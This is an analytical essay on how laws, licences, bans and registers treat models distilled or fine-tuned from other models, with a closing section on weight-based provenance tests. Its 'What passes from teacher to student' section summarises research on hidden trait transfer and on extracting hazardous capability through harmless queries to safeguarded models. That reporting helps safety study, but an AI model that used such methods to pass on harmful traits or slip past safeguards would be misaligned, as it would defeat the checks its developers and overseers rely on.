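Meta had reported 50.5 on GPQA Diamond for Llama 3.3, so the fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap to R1, if the two companies' test conditions were comparable. The models in the last two rows start from the same Qwen base. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it still did much worse than the one trained on R1's outputs.

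The Llama and Qwen students score about the same although their weights come from different companies, which suggests that much of their reasoning ability came from the examples they were trained on. A rule based only on weights would put the two students in different families, and neither in R1's.

### What passes from teacher to student

Imitation doesn't always transfer ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training data didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. DeepSeek's distillation probably worked better largely because it used stronger base models and long worked solutions.

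Safeguards transfer less reliably than capabilities. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that R1-Distill-Llama-70B was less safe than the Llama model DeepSeek built it from. Maldonado warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) that student models may inherit a frontier model's capabilities but not its protections.

A student model can gain a dangerous ability even from harmless answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues asked safeguarded frontier models harmless questions about subjects close to hazardous chemistry, then trained open models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap on hazardous tasks between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, although the safeguards had worked as intended on every request.

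A student model can also pick up traits that no reader would find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't purely numerical, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

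Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on those lists gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time. The original model, without this training, never did, and students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

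The traits passed reliably from teacher to student only when both had started from the same weights. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano had no consistent effect on a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, and an OpenAI employee told the researchers that the two share a starting point.

The paper includes a proof that helps to explain this. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose the teacher is the common starting model plus a small change Δ in its weights, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is:

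Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So training the student to imitate the teacher on any material, even lists of numbers, either moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The argument fails if the student started from different weights from the teacher, because J is then different.

The effect is also fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

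Dune started from separate weights, so it is unlikely to have picked up hidden traits from Alder. The risk is greater within the Alder family, whose models descend from the same weights. If someone fine-tuned a clean copy of Alder on text from a harmful version of Alder-F, the copy could acquire some of the harm even if they had checked the text carefully.

### New York's distillation clause

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 counted some models trained on another model's outputs as frontier models. The New York State Senate's text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

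As introduced, the bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Alder met both parts of the first test. Dune is smaller and cost about $7 million. It would have been a frontier model if its capabilities were similar or equivalent to Alder's.

Without the clause, a company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell only students that fell below the main threshold. Dune took 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of that threshold, and a student trained with so little compute can approach its teacher on some tasks, as R1's students did.

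But the clause would have been hard to apply. Dune's maker would have needed to know Alder's training compute and its cost, which many developers don't publish. The text didn't say how to measure similarity. Read literally, "supervised learning" didn't include reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. The clause also didn't cover a model distilled from Dune, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training compute and cost.

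In practice, the distillation clause would mainly have covered small models from companies that were already large. The bill as introduced placed its duties on "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million on compute. In January 2026, *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) gave the test as $500 million in annual revenue, with the distillation clause still in place. A small company that made only Dune would have had no duties under either test.

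Morrison Foerster presents the March 2026 amendments, which removed the clause, as a way to bring the act into line with California's law. Legislators may therefore have removed it more to make the definitions uniform than because they objected to this one. Under both laws, Alder's own developer could now release a student like Dune without the transparency report that a new frontier model needs, unless the student counted as a "substantially modified version" of Alder, a phrase that doesn't suit a model with entirely new weights.

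### How the EU counts distillation

The European Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student model's training compute. For a student that might pose systemic risk, however, it does count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data that is later discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

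Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of the figure for training. Suppose Alder uses 500 billion weights for each token and wrote 200 billion tokens for Dune:

- 2 × 5×10^11 × 2×10^11 = 2×10^23 FLOP for the answers
- 5×10^24 + 2×10^23 = 5.2×10^24 FLOP in total

Dune is far above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model but only about halfway to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Alder would have had to generate about five trillion tokens to push Dune over the higher threshold. Dune's maker is the provider of a new general-purpose model because of its own training run, and Alder's 2×10^26 FLOP doesn't affect that.

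If the maker published Alder's answers, it could leave out the 2×10^23 as well. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This is reasonable for text that a developer finds on the web, but odd for text that the developer generated and posted itself. A company just above the threshold could get below it by publishing its dataset. If the teacher model is closed, a customer may not know how many weights it has and can only guess at the compute used to generate its answers.

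The result could be different if Alder's own developer had made the student. Under the Commission's lifecycle approach, the student could then count as Alder, with all of Alder's duties. But a large pre-training run of its own would seem to start a new lifecycle. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute whenever someone distils it. The Commission's list of exclusions contradicts that interpretation, although the lifecycle approach could have a similar result for a developer's own students.

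The one-third rule for modifications applies to R1-Distill-Llama-70B because DeepSeek altered Meta's weights. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 7×10^10 × 1.5×10^13 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and it trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 3.4×10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% of the original. Under the guidelines, DeepSeek would not have become a provider, even though the fine-tuning turned an ordinary chat model into a strong reasoner.

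### What licences and terms of service call a student

Under Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate Gemma is a derivative, and Google's use restrictions apply to it. The terms define "Model Derivatives" to include any model "created by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output of Gemma" so that it performs similarly to Gemma, and they specifically mention training on synthetic data. Gemma's outputs are not themselves derivatives.

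Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 doesn't call a student model, one trained on another model's outputs, a derivative. But anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve a model, and then distributes that model, must "include 'Llama' at the beginning" of its name. DeepSeek put "Llama" near the end of its student model's name, which doesn't follow the wording. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs.

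Closed developers usually restrict training on their models' outputs without saying whether the resulting model is a derivative. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic has a similar restriction. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, but someone who finds the same outputs on a public website may never have agreed to them. Two identical models could therefore have different legal positions depending on how their developers got the training text.

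### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. It said people linked to DeepSeek had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. News coverage of the memo gave no totals.

Anthropic did give totals eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 exchanges per account. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) breaks Anthropic's total into more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic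 accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that one illicit distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Someone may therefore have trained a student model on the outputs of a model like those the Commerce Department controlled in June.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, the last of which handles cybersecurity, named six companies in an advisory. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's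 apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) summarises the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral method used across the industry and that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

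The exchange counts can't settle this argument because they show how much text the companies may have collected, not how it affected their models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train the models it distilled from its own R1, but they could still have mattered if DeepSeek chose the questions well. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures don't measure how common the practice is across China.

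### Federal bills against extraction

Members of Congress have responded with bills that penalise the act of distilling and don't classify the resulting model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also meet one of three conditions:

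- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests or the coordinated use of many accounts. The government would publish a list of foreign attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It could also freeze their US assets.

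The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, uses a nearly identical definition but requires both penalties unless the president grants a waiver. The sponsors' announcement, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), describes the bill as merely authorising them.

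Neither bill sets a minimum amount of extraction or requires the student to resemble its teacher. Both depend partly on terms that the teacher's owner writes, so a company could turn permitted training into an attack by changing its contract. Maldonado supports the House bill's aim but argues that this makes the definition too broad. The Institute for Law & AI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

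The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill on 22 April, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argued that the memorandum needed the backing of specific accountability mechanisms. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in August. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the House version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put companies on the Entity List for distillation. As of October, the administration had listed none for that reason, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

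Dune's position under each rule depends on whether the rule looks at weights, compute, purpose or permission:

| Rule | Dune's position |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not a derivative, because it isn't a copy of Alder |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Frontier model if its capabilities are similar to Alder's |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended act | Not a frontier model, at 5×10^24 FLOP |
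| EU guidelines | New general-purpose model, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| Terms like Gemma 3's, if Alder had them | Derivative if its maker meant it to perform like Alder |
| A licence like Llama 3.3's, if Alder had it | Not called a derivative, but its name must begin with "Alder" |
| House and Senate bills | No attack, because Alder's weights are public |

If Alder were closed and its terms banned training on its outputs, making Dune could count as an extraction attack. The penalties would apply only if Dune's maker were foreign, and Dune itself would still have no special status.

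### How little teacher output is enough?

A rule that covers students needs to set a minimum amount of teacher output, because a lot of ordinary web text now comes from models. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't added such answers deliberately. If any amount of teacher output made a student a derivative, most recent language models would probably be derivatives of ChatGPT.

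Setting a minimum quantity of outputs doesn't work well either. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Reuters describes a similar project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

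If chatbots wrote 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token web collection, it would contain 15 billion tokens of chatbot text. The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1-Distill-Llama-70B come to about 4 billion tokens, at 5,000 tokens each. A limit on chatbot-written tokens that was high enough to exempt models trained on such a web collection would therefore also exempt R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Lowering the limit enough to cover a model trained on the 1,000 Gemini examples would bring in nearly every model.

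Purpose separates these cases better. The Gemini examples and DeepSeek's were deliberate attempts to give a student a particular teacher's abilities, and the web collection wasn't. Google's Gemma terms use this test, and the bills in Congress come close to it. But purpose is hard to prove, because most of the evidence is in the developer's records and the teacher's access logs, and a company could buy a dataset without asking who wrote it. Some Chinese developers have run into the same uncertainty and, according to Reuters, recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins.

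## How do bans and registers that use names treat what is built from the named model?

Since early 2025, US states, Congress and federal agencies have restricted DeepSeek by name. American companies have fine-tuned DeepSeek's models and trained their own models on its answers. Whether a ban covers these models depends on what the drafters named: DeepSeek's app, the company itself, or anything made with its technology. China's internet regulator instead lists by name the models that companies may offer to the public.

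### App, service or weights

People can use DeepSeek by installing its app, connecting their own software to its hosted service, or downloading the open weights and running them anywhere. The first two send the user's text to DeepSeek's servers in China. The third sends DeepSeek nothing, so a government worried about data has less reason to ban it.

The early state orders covered DeepSeek's app. In February 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul banned it from devices and networks run by New York's technology office, and Governor Glenn Youngkin barred Virginia's state employees from using it on state devices. An employee who queried R1 through Amazon's cloud would use DeepSeek's weights but not its app.

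Congress used two wordings in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. One, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, requires intelligence agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems. "Successor" covers a relaunch under a new name, but it would be hard to apply to weights on an American server.

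The other formula names the developer and binds the Department of Defense and its contractors. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines the banned technology as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The definition also includes anything developed by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. It applies no matter who runs the software, so it covers the app, the hosted service and the weights, even on an American company's servers.

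The affiliate wording is broad enough to include a university laboratory that took a grant from High Flyer. But it extends the ban to more developers, not to models that other people derive from their work. Only the word "successor" might cover those models, and Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* warns that it raises potentially complex questions of interpretation. The commas suggest that DeepSeek must have developed the successor too, which would make the word redundant, because the ban already covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. A court could avoid the redundancy by applying "successor" to other companies' models, but it would have to go against the sentence's grammar.

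Section 1532 also tells the defence secretary to consider excluding AI from a wider group of companies if he finds that it poses a national security risk. The group includes AI companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies and those domiciled in "covered nations", which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

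Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is on that list and has sued over it. A court order in July 2026 temporarily suspended one consequence of the listing, which concerns contracts with Alibaba and with companies that share its lobbyists. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told contracting officers in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. Section 1532 therefore doesn't ban Qwen, but the secretary could exclude it without a new law.

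The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went furthest. Its order of 24 July 2026, published on 20 October, applies to civilian agencies. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes two instructions:

- Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products" from procurement.
- They must remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

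Only the second instruction mentions other companies' products. Read literally, the instructions would let an agency buy an American fine-tune of R1 and then require the agency to remove it at once. DHS can't have intended that, and contractors would be unwise to rely on the literal reading. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued orders under the same supply-chain law, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek.

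### Testing the wording on real models

Amazon and Microsoft began offering R1 on their clouds in January 2025. Section 1532 covers those versions because DeepSeek developed the weights. The DHS order covers them too, although most of the reasons reported in ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) don't apply to them. DHS was worried about data stored in China, personal details that users give when they open accounts, and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

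R1 1776 is a harder case. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released it in February 2025 after fine-tuning R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors restrict. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained on roughly 40,000 prompts. If each example was 2,000 tokens long and was used once, the fine-tuning took about 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 8×10^7 ≈ 1.8×10^19 FLOP. That is about 0.0005% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from.

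It is unclear whether Perplexity or DeepSeek counts as the developer of R1 1776 under section 1532. Perplexity made and released the model, but DeepSeek did nearly all the training. A useful comparison is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Meta's Llama with a comparatively small amount of further training by DeepSeek. A defence official would surely treat that model as DeepSeek's AI. If a light fine-tune is enough to make DeepSeek the developer of a Llama model, it should also make Perplexity the developer of R1 1776.

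The official could avoid this by accepting that a model can have two developers, which would put both models under the ban. That reading suits the law's purpose, because hidden behaviour in R1's weights could survive such a small fine-tune. But section 1532 has no phrase like "in whole or in part", which Congress had used against an earlier company. The text allows either reading, so a defence contractor that wanted to use R1 1776 would be wise to ask for a waiver.

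Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from a Llama model and trained it partly on R1's answers, which is a form of distillation. DeepSeek didn't develop it in any ordinary sense, so section 1532 probably doesn't apply. But the DHS wording could include it, because Nvidia used R1 to develop it. The same wording could even include an accounting program whose author got coding help from DeepSeek's chatbot. The word "implementations" may be there to prevent such results, but it has no settled meaning.

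Many American products now start from other Chinese models. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, and then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, which is about nine times the EU's one-third limit. None of the DeepSeek bans covers Composer 2. The defence secretary could exclude AI "developed by" Moonshot, but Cursor would have a much better claim to be the developer of Composer 2 than Perplexity has to be the developer of its own model.

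| Model | Section 6604 (intelligence systems) | Section 1532 (defence) | DHS order (civilian agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| R1 on an American cloud | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| R1 1776 | Probably not covered | Disputable | Covered by the removal instruction |
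| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Not covered | Probably not covered | Arguably covered by the removal instruction |
| Composer 2 | Not covered | Not covered without further action by the secretary | Not covered |

Under the DHS order, civilian contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have used such products, and report any use within three business days of finding it. But they may not be able to find out which base model a supplier used. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2, for example, did not mention Kimi.

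### "In whole or in part"

Congress's best-known ban on a named software company is section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018, passed in 2017. It prohibits federal agencies from using any hardware, software or services "developed or provided, in whole or in part, by" Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company. The ban also covers any successor entity, companies under common control with Kaspersky, and companies it majority-owns. The procurement rules that implement the ban also cover products containing components that use Kaspersky's software.

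A DeepSeek ban in those words would cover R1 1776, which DeepSeek plainly developed in part. It would probably also cover every other fine-tune, merge and compressed copy of R1, however distant. Whether it covered distilled models would still be arguable, because a teacher model's answers influence the student model without becoming part of its software.

However, "in part" has no minimum. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, includes some code that DeepSeek published to speed up their calculations. Under the Kaspersky wording, an agency might be unable to use vLLM even to run a model trained from scratch in California.

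The defence rules on the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE use a narrower formula. For nuclear and homeland defence missions, they prohibit systems in which the companies' products are critical technology or "a substantial or essential component". R1 is an essential component of R1 1776, which wouldn't exist without it. vLLM would be easier to exempt because the code in it is replaceable. Under this test, officials would also have to make a judgement about models like Composer 2, where the later developer did most of the training, but they would at least be judging how much the product depends on the named company.

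### May Congress name a company?

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was one. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. The law obviously singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether it was a punishment.

The court considered whether the ban resembled historical punishments, whether it reasonably served a purpose other than punishment given the burden it imposed, and whether Congress had meant to punish Kaspersky. It concluded that Congress was protecting federal computers. Kaspersky could still sell to customers outside the federal government, and Congress didn't have to deal with every risky antivirus product at once.

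The 2024 law on TikTok went beyond government purchasing. It named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and in effect required ByteDance to sell the American business or shut it down. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. It held that the law was not a bill of attainder, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge, relying on the government's interest in preventing China from collecting data about 170 million American users. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow.

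These rulings make the DeepSeek provisions in the defence act fairly safe, since they restrict only what the government and its contractors use on government work. A law that banned everyone in the United States from running R1 or its fine-tunes would be much harder to defend. DeepSeek couldn't escape such a ban through a sale, because it has already given the weights away, and a copy of R1 on a laptop sends no data to China. Perplexity could also argue that it is an American publisher and that China doesn't control its model. The attainder clause restricts legislatures, so it wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department's letters about Fable and Mythos.

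The TikTok case also led to an official decision about a derivative. Under the 2024 law, the American business can't cooperate with ByteDance in operating a recommendation algorithm after a sale. In the deal that closed in January 2026, a new American-controlled company licensed ByteDance's algorithm and agreed to retrain it on American users' data, with Oracle overseeing its security. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company. Trump had already determined in September 2025 that the arrangement met the law's requirements. So retraining and control by a new operator were enough under that law, even though the algorithm descended from ByteDance's. DHS takes the opposite approach to American fine-tunes of DeepSeek.

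### From "American AI" to foreign components

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a rule that named no developer. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have limited contractors to American AI systems, defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It would also have prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). R1 1776 might have qualified as American under the definition, but its R1 weights would have been a prohibited component. Composer 2 would have had the same problem.

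After objections from industry, GSA replaced the ban in June with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from American companies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, became acceptable if they created no security or foreign-control risk. A base model's weights are hardly incidental to its fine-tune. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those still concerned that the clause might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

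The final clause took effect on 19 October and distinguishes models by how much their developers publish. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) defines a fully open model as one whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and training data, and an open-weight model as one released without the training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's terms on foreign origin and control down the supply chain for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

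R1 is open-weight rather than fully open because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, and nothing Perplexity did could change that. The distinction is defensible because outsiders can look for deliberate manipulation much more easily in published training data than in weights. But very few leading models are fully open, so the exception will help few products.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must also disclose whether a model was changed to comply with a foreign government's requirements. For R1 1776, the answer depends on whether one looks at the finished model or its history, because DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese content rules and Perplexity then tried to undo that training. A cautious contractor would disclose both changes.

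The clause does expressly address one kind of derivative. A contractor that fine-tunes a model specially for the government keeps the base model but must delete the fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model.

### China's register of named models

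Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the Chinese public, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Purely internal use is exempt. The CAC publishes lists that give each model's name, the company that filed it, its province and the date. Companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024, according to the CAC's notices, and more than 700 by the end of 2025.

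Under the CAC's January 2025 notice, an application that "directly" calls a filed model's abilities, through an interface or by other means, can follow a shorter procedure by registering with the provincial office. There were 105 such registrations by the end of 2024. Services must show users the name and number of the filed model they use, whereas American contractors have to find out from their suppliers which model a service is built on.

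The notice doesn't define "directly", but local regulators and Chinese lawyers generally take it to exclude a model the company has trained further, so a fine-tune needs its own filing. Suppose Alder were on the CAC's list. A Chinese company that put Alder behind a new interface, with its own system prompt and a database of company documents, would only have to register. If it used Alder-F, it would need a full filing, even though the fine-tuning cost $28,000. The EU's limit is far higher, and the same company could spend $93 million before it became a provider.

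The low limit makes sense because the CAC is mainly concerned with what a service will say, and a small fine-tune can change that. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company assessing its service before filing needed at least 2,000 questions to test the content of the model's answers, and at least another 500 that the model should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the second set. A company that only calls a filed model can rely largely on the original developer's tests, but fine-tuning may undo the refusals those tests measured.

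The CAC treats a developer's own updates more leniently. The 2024 standard required a developer to repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but didn't require a new filing each time. Many names on the list have no version number. Baidu's entry, for example, is "文心一言" (ERNIE Bot), a chatbot whose underlying model Baidu has replaced several times. The name therefore works like an alias, staying with the product when the model changes.

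The 2024 standard also required companies that build on someone else's base model to use one that had been filed. Foreign developers such as Meta hadn't filed their models, so a Chinese company couldn't fine-tune Llama for a public chatbot and comply, however thoroughly it tested the result. R1 1776 is built on a Chinese company's model, but it would still fail because Perplexity trained it to answer questions that a filed model has to refuse.

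## Can anyone tell which checkpoint a model came from?

A federal contractor that has to report products built on DeepSeek's models must find out which model a supplier started from, and the supplier may not want to say. The evidence can come from developers' records, the weights, or the models' answers.

### What records can prove

The most common record of a model's parent is the one its uploader declares on Hugging Face, which may be missing or wrong. A hash identifies an exact copy but can't link a fine-tune to its base. A signed manifest can record that link. The developer lists the hash of every file in a release, adds a statement such as "fine-tuned from the model with this hash", and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the files have changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released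 software for signing models in April 2025.

A signature doesn't make the statement true, so a startup that had secretly fine-tuned Alder could sign a manifest declaring its model original. To check, a regulator could ask for checkpoints from throughout the training run and repeat a stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", but other researchers have since shown that people can forge such records.

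### A test on the weights, step by step

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs no records, only the two models' weights. The test tries to reject the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the two models started from separate random weights. This assumption is false for Alder and Alder-F, because Alder-F started from Alder's weights.

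The test relies on the numbering of the hidden units in each layer, which also affects whether two models can be averaged. A fine-tune mostly keeps its base's numbering, but separately trained models have no reason to share one. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same block of weights from both models, with one row of numbers for each hidden unit.
2. Compare every row in the first model with every row in the second, using cosine similarity (1 means that two rows point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated).
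3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original numbering, using r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the numbers of two paired units.
5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that high if the null hypothesis is true.
6. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values.

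Suppose a layer has four units. If the best pairing is 1–1, 2–2, 3–3 and 4–4, every d is zero and r = 1. If it is 1–2, 2–1, 3–4 and 4–3, every d is 1 or −1 and r = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. For separately trained models, all 24 possible pairings are equally likely, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units in each of these layers, so the number of possible pairings has almost 40,000 digits.

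Random initialisation and ordinary training don't depend on how units are numbered, so the pairings are equally likely whatever data the developers used. The p-values of unrelated models are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a regulator who acts only on p-values below 0.001 will wrongly accuse one unrelated model in a thousand. The guarantee requires an assumption about the training of only one of the two models, so Alder's developer could rely on a positive result without trusting the suspect model's maker.

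Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with Llama 2 7B's architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the published examples had p-values below 2.2×10^-308, about the smallest number ordinary software can store. The p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and ran four tests at each of four checkpoints. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

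Llemma, one of the related models, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. That extra training is 37.5% of Llama 2's own, which is above the EU's one-third limit. The test can therefore prove descent even when the EU guidelines would treat the result as another company's new model.

The basic test requires the two models to have the same architecture and assumes nobody has disguised either of them. A second version needs neither condition but lacks the exact guarantee. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs were still spread almost evenly, and it recognised a Llama 2 fine-tune even after the researchers retrained one of its layers from scratch.

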